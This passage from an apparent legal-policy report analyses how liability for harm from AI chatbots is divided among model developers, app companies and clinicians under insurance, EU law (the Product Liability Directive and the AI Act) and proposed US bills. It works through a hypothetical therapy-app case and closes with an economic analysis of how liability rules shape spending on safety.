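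Some specialist insurers cover these risks. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy could help an app company whose supplier changes the model without notice, but it may not pay if the app was already missing the same kinds of crises when it was assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched that year, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard.

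Large developers can also pay from their own funds. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Either amount would cover the therapy-app user's claim, but might not cover thousands of similar claims.

If the app company had a $1 million policy that covered the injury, it could pay its full share, and the user would recover her $2 million under either liability rule. If the policy excluded generative AI, she would lose $800,000 under several liability, while under joint and several liability with reallocation, the developer and the clinician would have to pay that amount. A developer that sells to therapy app companies therefore has good reason to ask to see their insurance policies as well as getting a signed indemnity.

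## How the European Union divides liability

In the United States, the amount the therapy-app user can collect depends partly on her state's rule about unpaid shares. The European Union (EU) has a single rule for defective products, under which each liable company owes the injured person the whole loss. The rule appears in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

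Older products, including apps launched in 2025, stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. This holds unless the maker changes a product so much that a court treats it as new. Switching an app to a new AI model might be such a change, but courts have not yet decided.

### Software, apps and models

The new directive counts software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) treat a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. But the recitals also exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so a version of the argument over the mushroom encyclopedia arises in Europe too.

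An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite this ruling, but an injured user seems to have the better argument. A newspaper prints what an author wrote, whereas a chatbot's software produces the advice, so dangerous advice is evidence of how the product behaves.

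A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, so they should expect more safety from an app for people in crisis than from a homework app. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice ruled that pacemakers from a group with a potential defect could count as defective without proof that each one was faulty. A user could argue that a model with a known tendency to encourage self-harm is defective in the same way.

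The app company is liable as the manufacturer of the app. The model's developer is also liable if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. Components include intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work, so a model that the app reaches through an API should qualify. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. It would have a strong defence if, for example, the app company's system prompt told the model never to mention crisis lines.

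Under US law, the supplier of a sound component can also be liable if it played a substantial role in integrating that component into the product. The directive has no such rule, so a developer that helped build a badly designed app around a sound model would be liable only under national negligence law. However, a European user can also sue a foreign manufacturer's importer or EU representative, which is useful because most leading developers are American.

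### Changes to a model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. If it doesn't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard.

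An app company that downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safety training and sells the result would probably meet this test. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed, though that is hard to show because a model's weights all work together.

A developer that sells fine-tuning through its API will find it harder to blame the customer, because the directive treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it. A developer that can still update its model also remains responsible for defects that arise after release, including those caused by a missing safety update.

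The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An app company that builds such a model into a paid app is solely liable for the model's defects. A large developer that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services may not qualify for the exemption.

### Evidence and proof

As under strict liability in the United States, the user must prove a defect, damage and causation, but not carelessness. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

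Such orders are fairly routine in American litigation but a large change in some European countries. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith, notes that companies may have to compile evidence into an understandable form instead of just handing over documents. The therapy-app user could then get a readable account of the system prompt, the filter's settings and the safety tests.

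Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the user suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The last ground resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. Once the user has established a defect, courts also presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

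A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The user then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. According to the recitals, she can prove this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

The outcome is less clear if the app company has deleted its logs. The disclosure duty covers evidence at the company's disposal, so it might argue that it has nothing left to disclose.

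A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, knowledge that emerges during that period also counts. A developer could not use this defence if published tests had already revealed the fault, even if its own staff had not read them.

### Who pays in the end

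The companies are jointly and severally liable, and a mistake by a third party, such as a clinician, does not reduce what they owe the user. A court may reduce the user's award if she was at fault. Neither contracts nor national laws may cap a company's liability to her under the directive.

A company that pays compensation can seek repayment from the others under national law, so the indemnities in developers' contracts still matter. The directive lets small software firms protect themselves from these claims by contract. For example, an app company that buys a crisis filter from a small firm can agree not to seek repayment from that firm, though the user can still sue it.

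### Wrong diagnoses and wrong legal briefs

The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to property and private data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so if an app measurably worsens a user's depression, she may have a claim even without bodily harm, though she might not in the United States.

Strict liability does not cover purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are strictly liable for injuries but not for money that an agent loses.

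The directive also does not cover professional services themselves. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer use the same model, and it invents a fact in each case. If the doctor misses a tumour as a result, the patient can sue the doctor for negligence under national law and the companies behind the tool for a defective product. If the lawyer loses a €200,000 claim as a result, the client can sue only the lawyer, unless national law offers another route. The lawyer may then try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's contract will probably cap its liability.

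The distinction makes some sense because injuries are usually worse than lost money, but it works badly for a tenant who loses her flat after following an app's advice. There is no lawyer she can sue, and her best remaining claim is probably under her contract with the app company.

### Late and uneven national laws

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that were at an early stage and five that had made no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

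A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. If her country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. She may also be able to claim compensation from the state under *Francovich v. Italy* (1991).

National laws will also differ in some respects. Finland excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden seem to make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain, which may conflict with the directive. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission to clarify the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

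### Medical devices built on general models

European medical device law, like American law, applies to a product based on what the manufacturer says it is for. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, which excludes general-purpose and wellness software. As under FDA rules, the company that sells a depression app is responsible for the whole product, including the general-purpose model inside it, and the model's developer is responsible only if it offers the model for a medical purpose.

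Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in class IIa or higher before they are sold. Europe also lacks the broad US exemption for software that helps doctors decide. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a program that checks a patient's prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses is a medical device.

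If an app company skips the regulation's assessment by calling its depression app a wellness product, an injured user can cite the violation to obtain a presumption that the app was defective. Passing the assessment does not bar users from suing, unlike full premarket approval in the United States. The regulation also requires manufacturers to arrange enough financial cover for their potential product liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. This should leave fewer users with a claim against a company that cannot pay, though a small firm's cover may still fall well short of $2 million.

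### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include medical devices that a notified body (an independent assessor) must assess, and systems for certain listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients or helping judges research the law. An app that advises tenants is not on the list.

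An app company that builds a product on a developer's model is the provider of its own system from the start. Article 25 of the AI Act applies mainly to systems that someone else has already put on the market. As enacted in 2024, it makes a deployer the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to sort emergency patients would take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

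The original provider would no longer be responsible for that system under the AI Act, but it would have to give the hospital the necessary information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer whose terms ban clinical use might therefore owe no help to a hospital that ignores the ban.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, access and assistance the suppliers will give. This would give a small therapy-app company a legal basis for demanding test results from a large developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking either duty.

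However, the same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | In force since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

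Until then, users cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk rules to obtain a presumption of defect. Some of these rules may also stop applying to medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Article 25 in those cases. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where Article 25 does not apply directly.

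### Duties of model developers

Developers of general-purpose models already have separate duties, even if nobody uses their models for anything high-risk. They must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

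The EU's AI Office can now demand information and impose fines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the office began sending requests to developers about three weeks after its powers took effect. The duties it enforces help an app company choose a model, but a developer can meet them and still supply a model that gives a patient the wrong dose.

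The duty to tell users that they are talking to AI does little to prevent bad therapy. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that a chatbot can worsen a person's mental health over months of seemingly insignificant conversations, even if she knows it is software. Krook also cites evidence that labelling a chatbot as AI can increase users' trust.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

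In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to help people who sue for negligence over AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Claimants would usually still have had to prove the fault itself, although *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) describes the proposal as a presumption of fault. The proposal covered any loss that national negligence law recognised, which in some countries includes financial loss.

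The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

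Socialist and Green members want the proposal back. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the AI Act, argues that its fines punish companies but don't compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replies that the AI Act already regulates AI fully and that more regulation would hold back European developers.

Benifei is right that the AI Act does not compensate anyone, and this leaves a gap for financial loss. But the withdrawn proposal would have helped victims of bad advice less than its supporters suggest. Its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the harmful decision. A patient whose doctor followed a wrong suggestion would probably have gained nothing from it, and an app company could have argued that the exclusion also covered users who acted on its chatbot's advice.

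### The therapy-app case in Europe

Suppose the therapy app goes on sale in Germany in 2027, after Germany has adopted the directive, and the user again loses $2 million. If the model encouraged her to hurt herself, she can argue that this was an obvious malfunction, and the court would presume a defect. The developer and the app company would each owe her the full amount unless they rebutted the presumption or proved a defence. The clinician would be liable only for negligence.

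If the app company can pay only $200,000, the user can collect the other $1.8 million from the developer. The developer can then seek a contribution from the clinician if she was negligent. German law divides an insolvent party's unpaid share among the other liable parties, so the final split would be the same as in an American state with joint liability and reallocation. In a state with several liability, the user would bear the unpaid share.

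If instead the model was sound and only the app company's filter was defective, the developer would owe nothing under the directive. If the filter never flagged the chat, the clinician would probably owe nothing either, and the user could recover only from the app company's $200,000 and any insurance it had. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for people harmed by companies that are liable but insolvent, but does not require them to.

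## US bills that would assign liability

The EU has one rule for defective products, but claims in the US still depend mostly on state law. Members of Congress have proposed several federal liability rules, but none has passed. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent.

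In the U.S. Senate, the *RISE Act of 2025* would protect developers when a professional uses their product, while the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make developers the main defendants.

| | RISE Act (S. 2081) | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 12 June 2025, by Cynthia Lummis (Republican) | 29 September 2025, by Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) |
| Who counts as a developer | Anyone who builds, modifies or controls the product, or sells it under their own brand | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies it |
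| Losses | Any loss from an error in professional use | Physical, financial and reputational harm, and emotional distress |
| State law | Blocks state claims against an immune developer | Overrides state law only where the two conflict; states may be stricter |
| Earlier events | Conduct since 1 December 2025 | Any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm |

### The RISE Act

Under Lummis's bill, a developer is immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is a licensed individual who exercises independent judgement, such as a doctor, lawyer or therapist. To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current:

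- a model card, which describes the training data sources, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards
- a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt, any constitution used in training and the guidance for human raters

The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. It may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. These disclosures would help physicians, whose licensing boards expect them to understand tools that developers barely describe.

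The developer has 30 days to update all its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its model confuses two drugs with similar names. If a patient gets the wrong drug on 20 March, the developer is still immune unless its silence was reckless. If another patient gets the wrong drug on 10 April and the documents still have not been updated, the developer loses immunity for her injury, but only if the missing update caused the injury. The developer could argue that it didn't, because her doctor never read the documents.

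The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than negligence. A developer that never tested its model on patients with kidney disease may have been careless but would probably remain immune. Developers have to disclose only the failures they know about, so the bill does not penalise them for failing to look for others.

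This can leave a patient with nobody to sue successfully. If a doctor gives a wrong dose that a tool recommended, and a competent doctor would have done the same, the doctor wins the malpractice case and the developer is immune. In *Sampson*, the heart-screening case, the developer escaped a negligence claim partly because its licence agreement left the decision to physicians. The RISE Act would give developers similar protection in every state, in return for disclosure.

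The bill could also leave professionals worse off, because it blocks "any claim arising under State law" against an immune developer over an error. Read literally, this would stop a doctor from seeking contribution from the developer, and might even stop a hospital from enforcing an indemnity it had negotiated.

The definition of a developer includes a company that sells a product under its own brand, regardless of who created the underlying technology. A firm that sells lawyers a drafting tool built on another company's model could therefore claim the immunity. But it would have to publish the product's full specification, and it may never have seen the model developer's guidance for human raters. If a court required the specification to include that guidance, the firm could qualify only by choosing a model whose developer had published it.

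The therapy app falls outside the bill because no professional used it to treat the user. The bill defines a client as someone who engages a professional's services and relies on that professional's judgement, but this user engaged an app. The clinician arguably used the product when she read flagged chats, but the harmful advice reached the user before any professional had considered it. Neither company could claim immunity, so state law would still decide the case.

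Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that developers currently face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity", and she is right, since patients could still sue over recklessness or fraud. The obvious objection, which Public Citizen raised with the medical boards, is that clinicians remain liable while AI companies avoid equivalent accountability. Congress could meet much of this objection by limiting disclosing developers' protection to strict liability claims, so that patients could still sue over careless testing.

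### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's bill would create a federal claim against developers. An injured person could win by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect. The defect claim is one of strict liability, which means it can succeed even if the developer took every possible care.

Several provisions would help people injured by chatbots. "Design" includes the choice of training data, the testing and any unexpected behaviour, so a developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody designed a model's tendency to encourage self-harm. A jury may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. Harm includes financial injury, so the tenant who lost $6,000 by following an app's advice could sue, even though the economic loss rule would normally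 bar her product claim.

Someone who claims careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The AI LEAD Act does not expressly attach that requirement to its strict liability claim. Read literally, the bill would be tougher on developers than the law in many states. This is surprising, since Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill partly to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a generally pro-business group.

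Deployers get much more protection. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, either for themselves or for others. The bill sets out three situations:

| Situation | What happens to the deployer |
|---|---|
| It substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use and so caused the harm | It is liable as a developer |
| It did neither, and the developer is in court and able to pay | The court must dismiss it from the suit if it asks |
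| The developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unreachable | It may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can then seek repayment |

A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Writing an ordinary system prompt would not qualify, but removing the safety training might, at least if the developer did not sell fine-tuning.

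The third situation matters most for app companies that run foreign open-weight models. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits, but a developer that had only posted weights online might ignore the rule. The app company would then be liable for the model as if it had trained it. This would give injured people someone to sue, although they could not collect more than the company has.

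Doctors and therapists are also deployers when they use AI at work. If a therapist relied on a tool from a start-up that later went bankrupt, a court could hold her strictly liable for the tool's defects, even if she had used it carefully. Her malpractice insurer might refuse to pay, because she would owe the money without having been negligent. Congress could easily avoid this by exempting professionals who are not at fault.

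The bill doesn't explain how to treat an app that contains another company's model. Its definition of "artificial intelligence system" includes any application that can make recommendations, so the therapy app and the model inside it both qualify. The app company designed and coded the app, which seems to make it the app's developer as well as a deployer of the model. Treating the company as the developer of its own app makes much more sense than treating it only as a deployer. A court that saw it only as a deployer would probably dismiss it from the case even when its crisis filter was at fault. The user would then have to prove a defect in a model that may have worked properly, or rely on state law.

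When both companies are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The phrase is confusing because joint liability normally covers the whole loss. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the words about portions, which suggests that they wanted ordinary joint liability. But a court would start from the bill's text, and the developer would argue that it owed only its portion.

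The bill also bans contract terms that waive rights, forbid a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI. The ban covers both consumer terms and contracts between developers and deployers. It would probably invalidate compulsory arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, and it could also invalidate caps such as Anthropic's limit of 12 months' fees. OpenAI's indemnity may survive because it makes the app company repay OpenAI without reducing what the injured user can claim. But the app company could argue that making it pay for OpenAI's fault does, in effect, limit OpenAI's liability.

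### Whether a usage policy shifts liability back

The bill gives developers a reason to forbid risky uses. A use the developer intends never counts as misuse or substantial modification, but an app company that knowingly breaks a usage policy may be misusing the model. If the therapy app ran on Claude, having the clinician read only flagged chats would break Anthropic's human-review rule, and the app company could not expect the court to dismiss it from the suit.

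OpenAI's policy would help OpenAI less because it is vague. The app company could argue that reviewing flagged chats counted as "appropriate involvement", which would make intentional misuse hard to prove.

Even a clear policy would usually add the app company as a defendant without removing the developer. Strict liability under the AI LEAD Act extends to products that are dangerous when people misuse them in foreseeable ways, and a developer that writes a rule against unlicensed therapy has plainly foreseen that misuse. The developer is excused from strict liability only if the harm was caused solely by a substantial modification that it did not reasonably anticipate. In a negligence claim, the policy could still be evidence that the developer took care, especially if the developer enforced it.

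Courts may infer the intended use from the target market only if the developer has not specified one, so a developer could name a narrow use in its terms while earning money from therapy apps it knew about. Congress could close this loophole by letting courts consider a developer's marketing and conduct in every case, as the FDA does for devices.

### Arguments over developer liability

Durbin argues in Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that "opening the courtroom" to victims will force companies to design for safety. The Tech Justice Law Project, which has helped represent families suing chatbot companies, endorsed the bill for the same reason. The bill's cosponsors also include Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk.

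The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes two further arguments for strict developer liability in its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026). The first is that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has the evidence. This argument is weaker in the United States than it sounds, because a plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand the developer's test results. The second is that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms that can hardly test or repair the model. The indemnities in current contracts fit this argument well.

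The main argument against the bill is Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability in general, that developers might withhold useful answers about health. The bill's rule on dismissing deployers also has a weakness, because experiments show that an app company can change a model's advice considerably with its system prompt alone. If courts dismiss app companies from lawsuits whenever the developer can pay, the bill will excuse companies that could have prevented many of the errors.

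Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Trump America AI Act*, a draft of nearly 300 pages released in March 2026, contains almost the same provisions on developers, deployers and waivers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. The law firm notes early doubts about whether the draft's heavy litigation burdens fit its aim of encouraging innovation.

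### The CLAIM Act draft

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help third parties like the insurer in the ChatGPT case, which blames the product for its legal bills but never used it.

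In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan describes the bill's target as harm caused by AI agents. An agent is usually a system that takes actions, such as a program that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy. The developer of a therapy chatbot would argue that it is not an agent because it only talks. The user might reply that a chatbot that conducts therapy by itself is doing a job, as an agent does. If the final bill leaves the term vague, courts will spend years deciding whether it covers therapy chatbots.

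The Trump administration also supports liability in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety requires that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. But Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) points out that existing law does not settle whether the company that designs a system or the one that deploys it should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties that could be liable: the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. The administration's position therefore leaves judges to decide who should pay, which is the hardest part of the problem.

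### New York and California

As introduced, New York's bill on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals would make a chatbot's owner or operator liable for responses that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave them. That version would exempt a developer that only licenses its technology to the operator. The amended version no longer lets users sue, so it would do little for an injured person, who could cite a violation only as evidence in a negligence case.

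New York and Illinois also have bills that would apply product liability to AI, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* Some states' bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that this applies even to deployers who could see little of how the model worked. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was more at fault.

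AB 316 therefore does not make anyone liable who was not liable before. The therapy-app company could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own, but it could still blame the developer for training the model badly. The law also does not clearly prevent OpenAI from arguing, as it does in Illinois, that a program cannot have knowledge or intent, because OpenAI would be disputing something the plaintiff has to prove, not claiming that the AI acted by itself. AB 316 is sensible but modest, and the argument it bans was probably never very strong against a company that had chosen to sell the product.

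### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could also change who is liable by blocking state laws. Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the *Great American AI Act* in June 2026. The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

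State rules on malpractice, negligence and licensing should remain in force under the ban because they apply to people and companies generally and do not target model development. The therapy-chatbot laws also fall outside the ban because they mostly regulate services and advertising. The ban would be much more likely to block a state statute that required developers to train models to handle suicidal users safely. A developer might even argue that a jury verdict for careless training amounts to such a rule, much as makers of FDA-approved devices have argued that verdicts against them amount to state requirements that federal law preempts.

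The draft soon met opposition. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Many observers expected it to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

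*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another bill, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September and had not yet published. It would require developers to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. This could leave victims of bad advice worse off. If an AI recommended the wrong dose to a patient, the federal duty would not help her, because a wrong dose is not a catastrophic risk, and she might lose a state law that did help. Blackburn's draft avoids this problem by expressly preserving states' common law, which includes negligence and malpractice.

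### The therapy-app case under each proposal

The table uses the jury's earlier split of fault, with 50% assigned to the app company, 30% to the developer and 20% to the clinician. The app company can pay only $200,000 of its $1 million share. Because the state uses several liability, the other defendants don't cover the shortfall, so without a new law the user would collect $1.2 million of her $2 million.

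| Measure | Who pays | What she collects |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | The same parties as now, because no professional used the app to treat her | $1.2 million |
| AI LEAD Act, app company dismissed | The developer, if the model was defective; the clinician under state malpractice law | Up to $2 million |
| AI LEAD Act, app company liable as a developer | Both companies, and the clinician under state law | $1.2 million if each company owes only its portion; $2 million under ordinary joint liability |
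| CLAIM Act draft | The developer, if the chatbot counts as an agent | Up to $2 million |
| New York bill, as amended | The same parties as now | $1.2 million |
| AB 316 | The same parties as now, but neither company may blame the AI's autonomy | No change |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably the same parties as now | Probably $1.2 million |

### After January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then lapses. The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act seem never to have left committee, so someone would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Their lead sponsors, Lummis and Durbin, are both leaving the Senate. Trahan's and Blackburn's drafts also need to be formally introduced.

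Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Their victory probably improves the chances that Congress will make developers liable. Hawley remains in the Senate and can reintroduce the AI LEAD Act with a Democratic partner. Trahan sits on the House committee that handles most technology bills. On the day Trahan released her draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That senator would normally chair the committee in the new Congress and could put her own plan ahead of immunity for developers.

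President Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, so Democrats may have to trade. The most likely deal is probably a federal liability rule in exchange for preempting some state laws, as the industry wants. Whether injured patients gain would depend on the clause that preserves or cancels their existing claims under state law.

The new Congress can affect AB 316 only by passing a law that overrides it. New York's bill must pass by 31 December 2026, when the state's two-year legislative term ends. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, and they could restore the right to sue in the new version.

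## How each allocation changes spending on safety

Liability rules also affect what companies do before anyone is hurt. A developer has more reason to test its model thoroughly if it expects to pay for injuries than if it expects an app company to pay. Economists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and a few have recently modelled companies that build on one another's AI.

### Two parties, two precautions

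Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has written much of the standard theory. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) separates accidents that only the injurer can prevent from those that the victim can help to prevent. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), he calls a precaution justified if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The best outcome minimizes the cost of precautions plus the harm that still occurs.

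The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply, the least-cost avoider, should bear it. This works well when one party's precaution makes the others' unnecessary. But the developer, the app company and the professional can often prevent different errors, so it may be worth paying for more than one precaution.

Suppose a therapy app's expected harm is 100 a year if nobody takes precautions. The developer can spend 10 on training its model to handle crises, which cuts the harm by 40. The app company can spend 10 on a better filter, which cuts it by 30. The two precautions prevent different injuries, so together they cut the harm by 70.

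| Who pays for the harm | Developer spends | App company spends | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 10 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| App company only, able to pay in full | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Each pays half | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| App company only, able to pay a fifth of any loss | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When each pays half, the training saves the developer 20 and the filter saves the app company 15, so each spends the 10 its precaution costs. They also do so under unequal splits, as long as the developer's share is between 25% and about 67%. The developer is the least-cost avoider here, and making it pay for everything is better than making the app company pay for everything. But it is still worse than sharing, because the app company then has no reason to buy the filter.

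*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) formally analyses the situation in the last row. The filter prevents 30 of harm, but the app company would have paid only a fifth of that, so spending 10 on the filter saves it only 6. Shavell (2005) adds that parties unable to pay for all the harm they cause also engage in the harmful activity too often. If the app is worth 40 to the company and its customers, it should not be sold, because its total cost is at least 50, but the company launches it because it expects to pay only 20. A law could require the company to hold enough assets or insurance to cover more of the harm. In this example, it would buy the filter if it could pay slightly more than a third of any loss.

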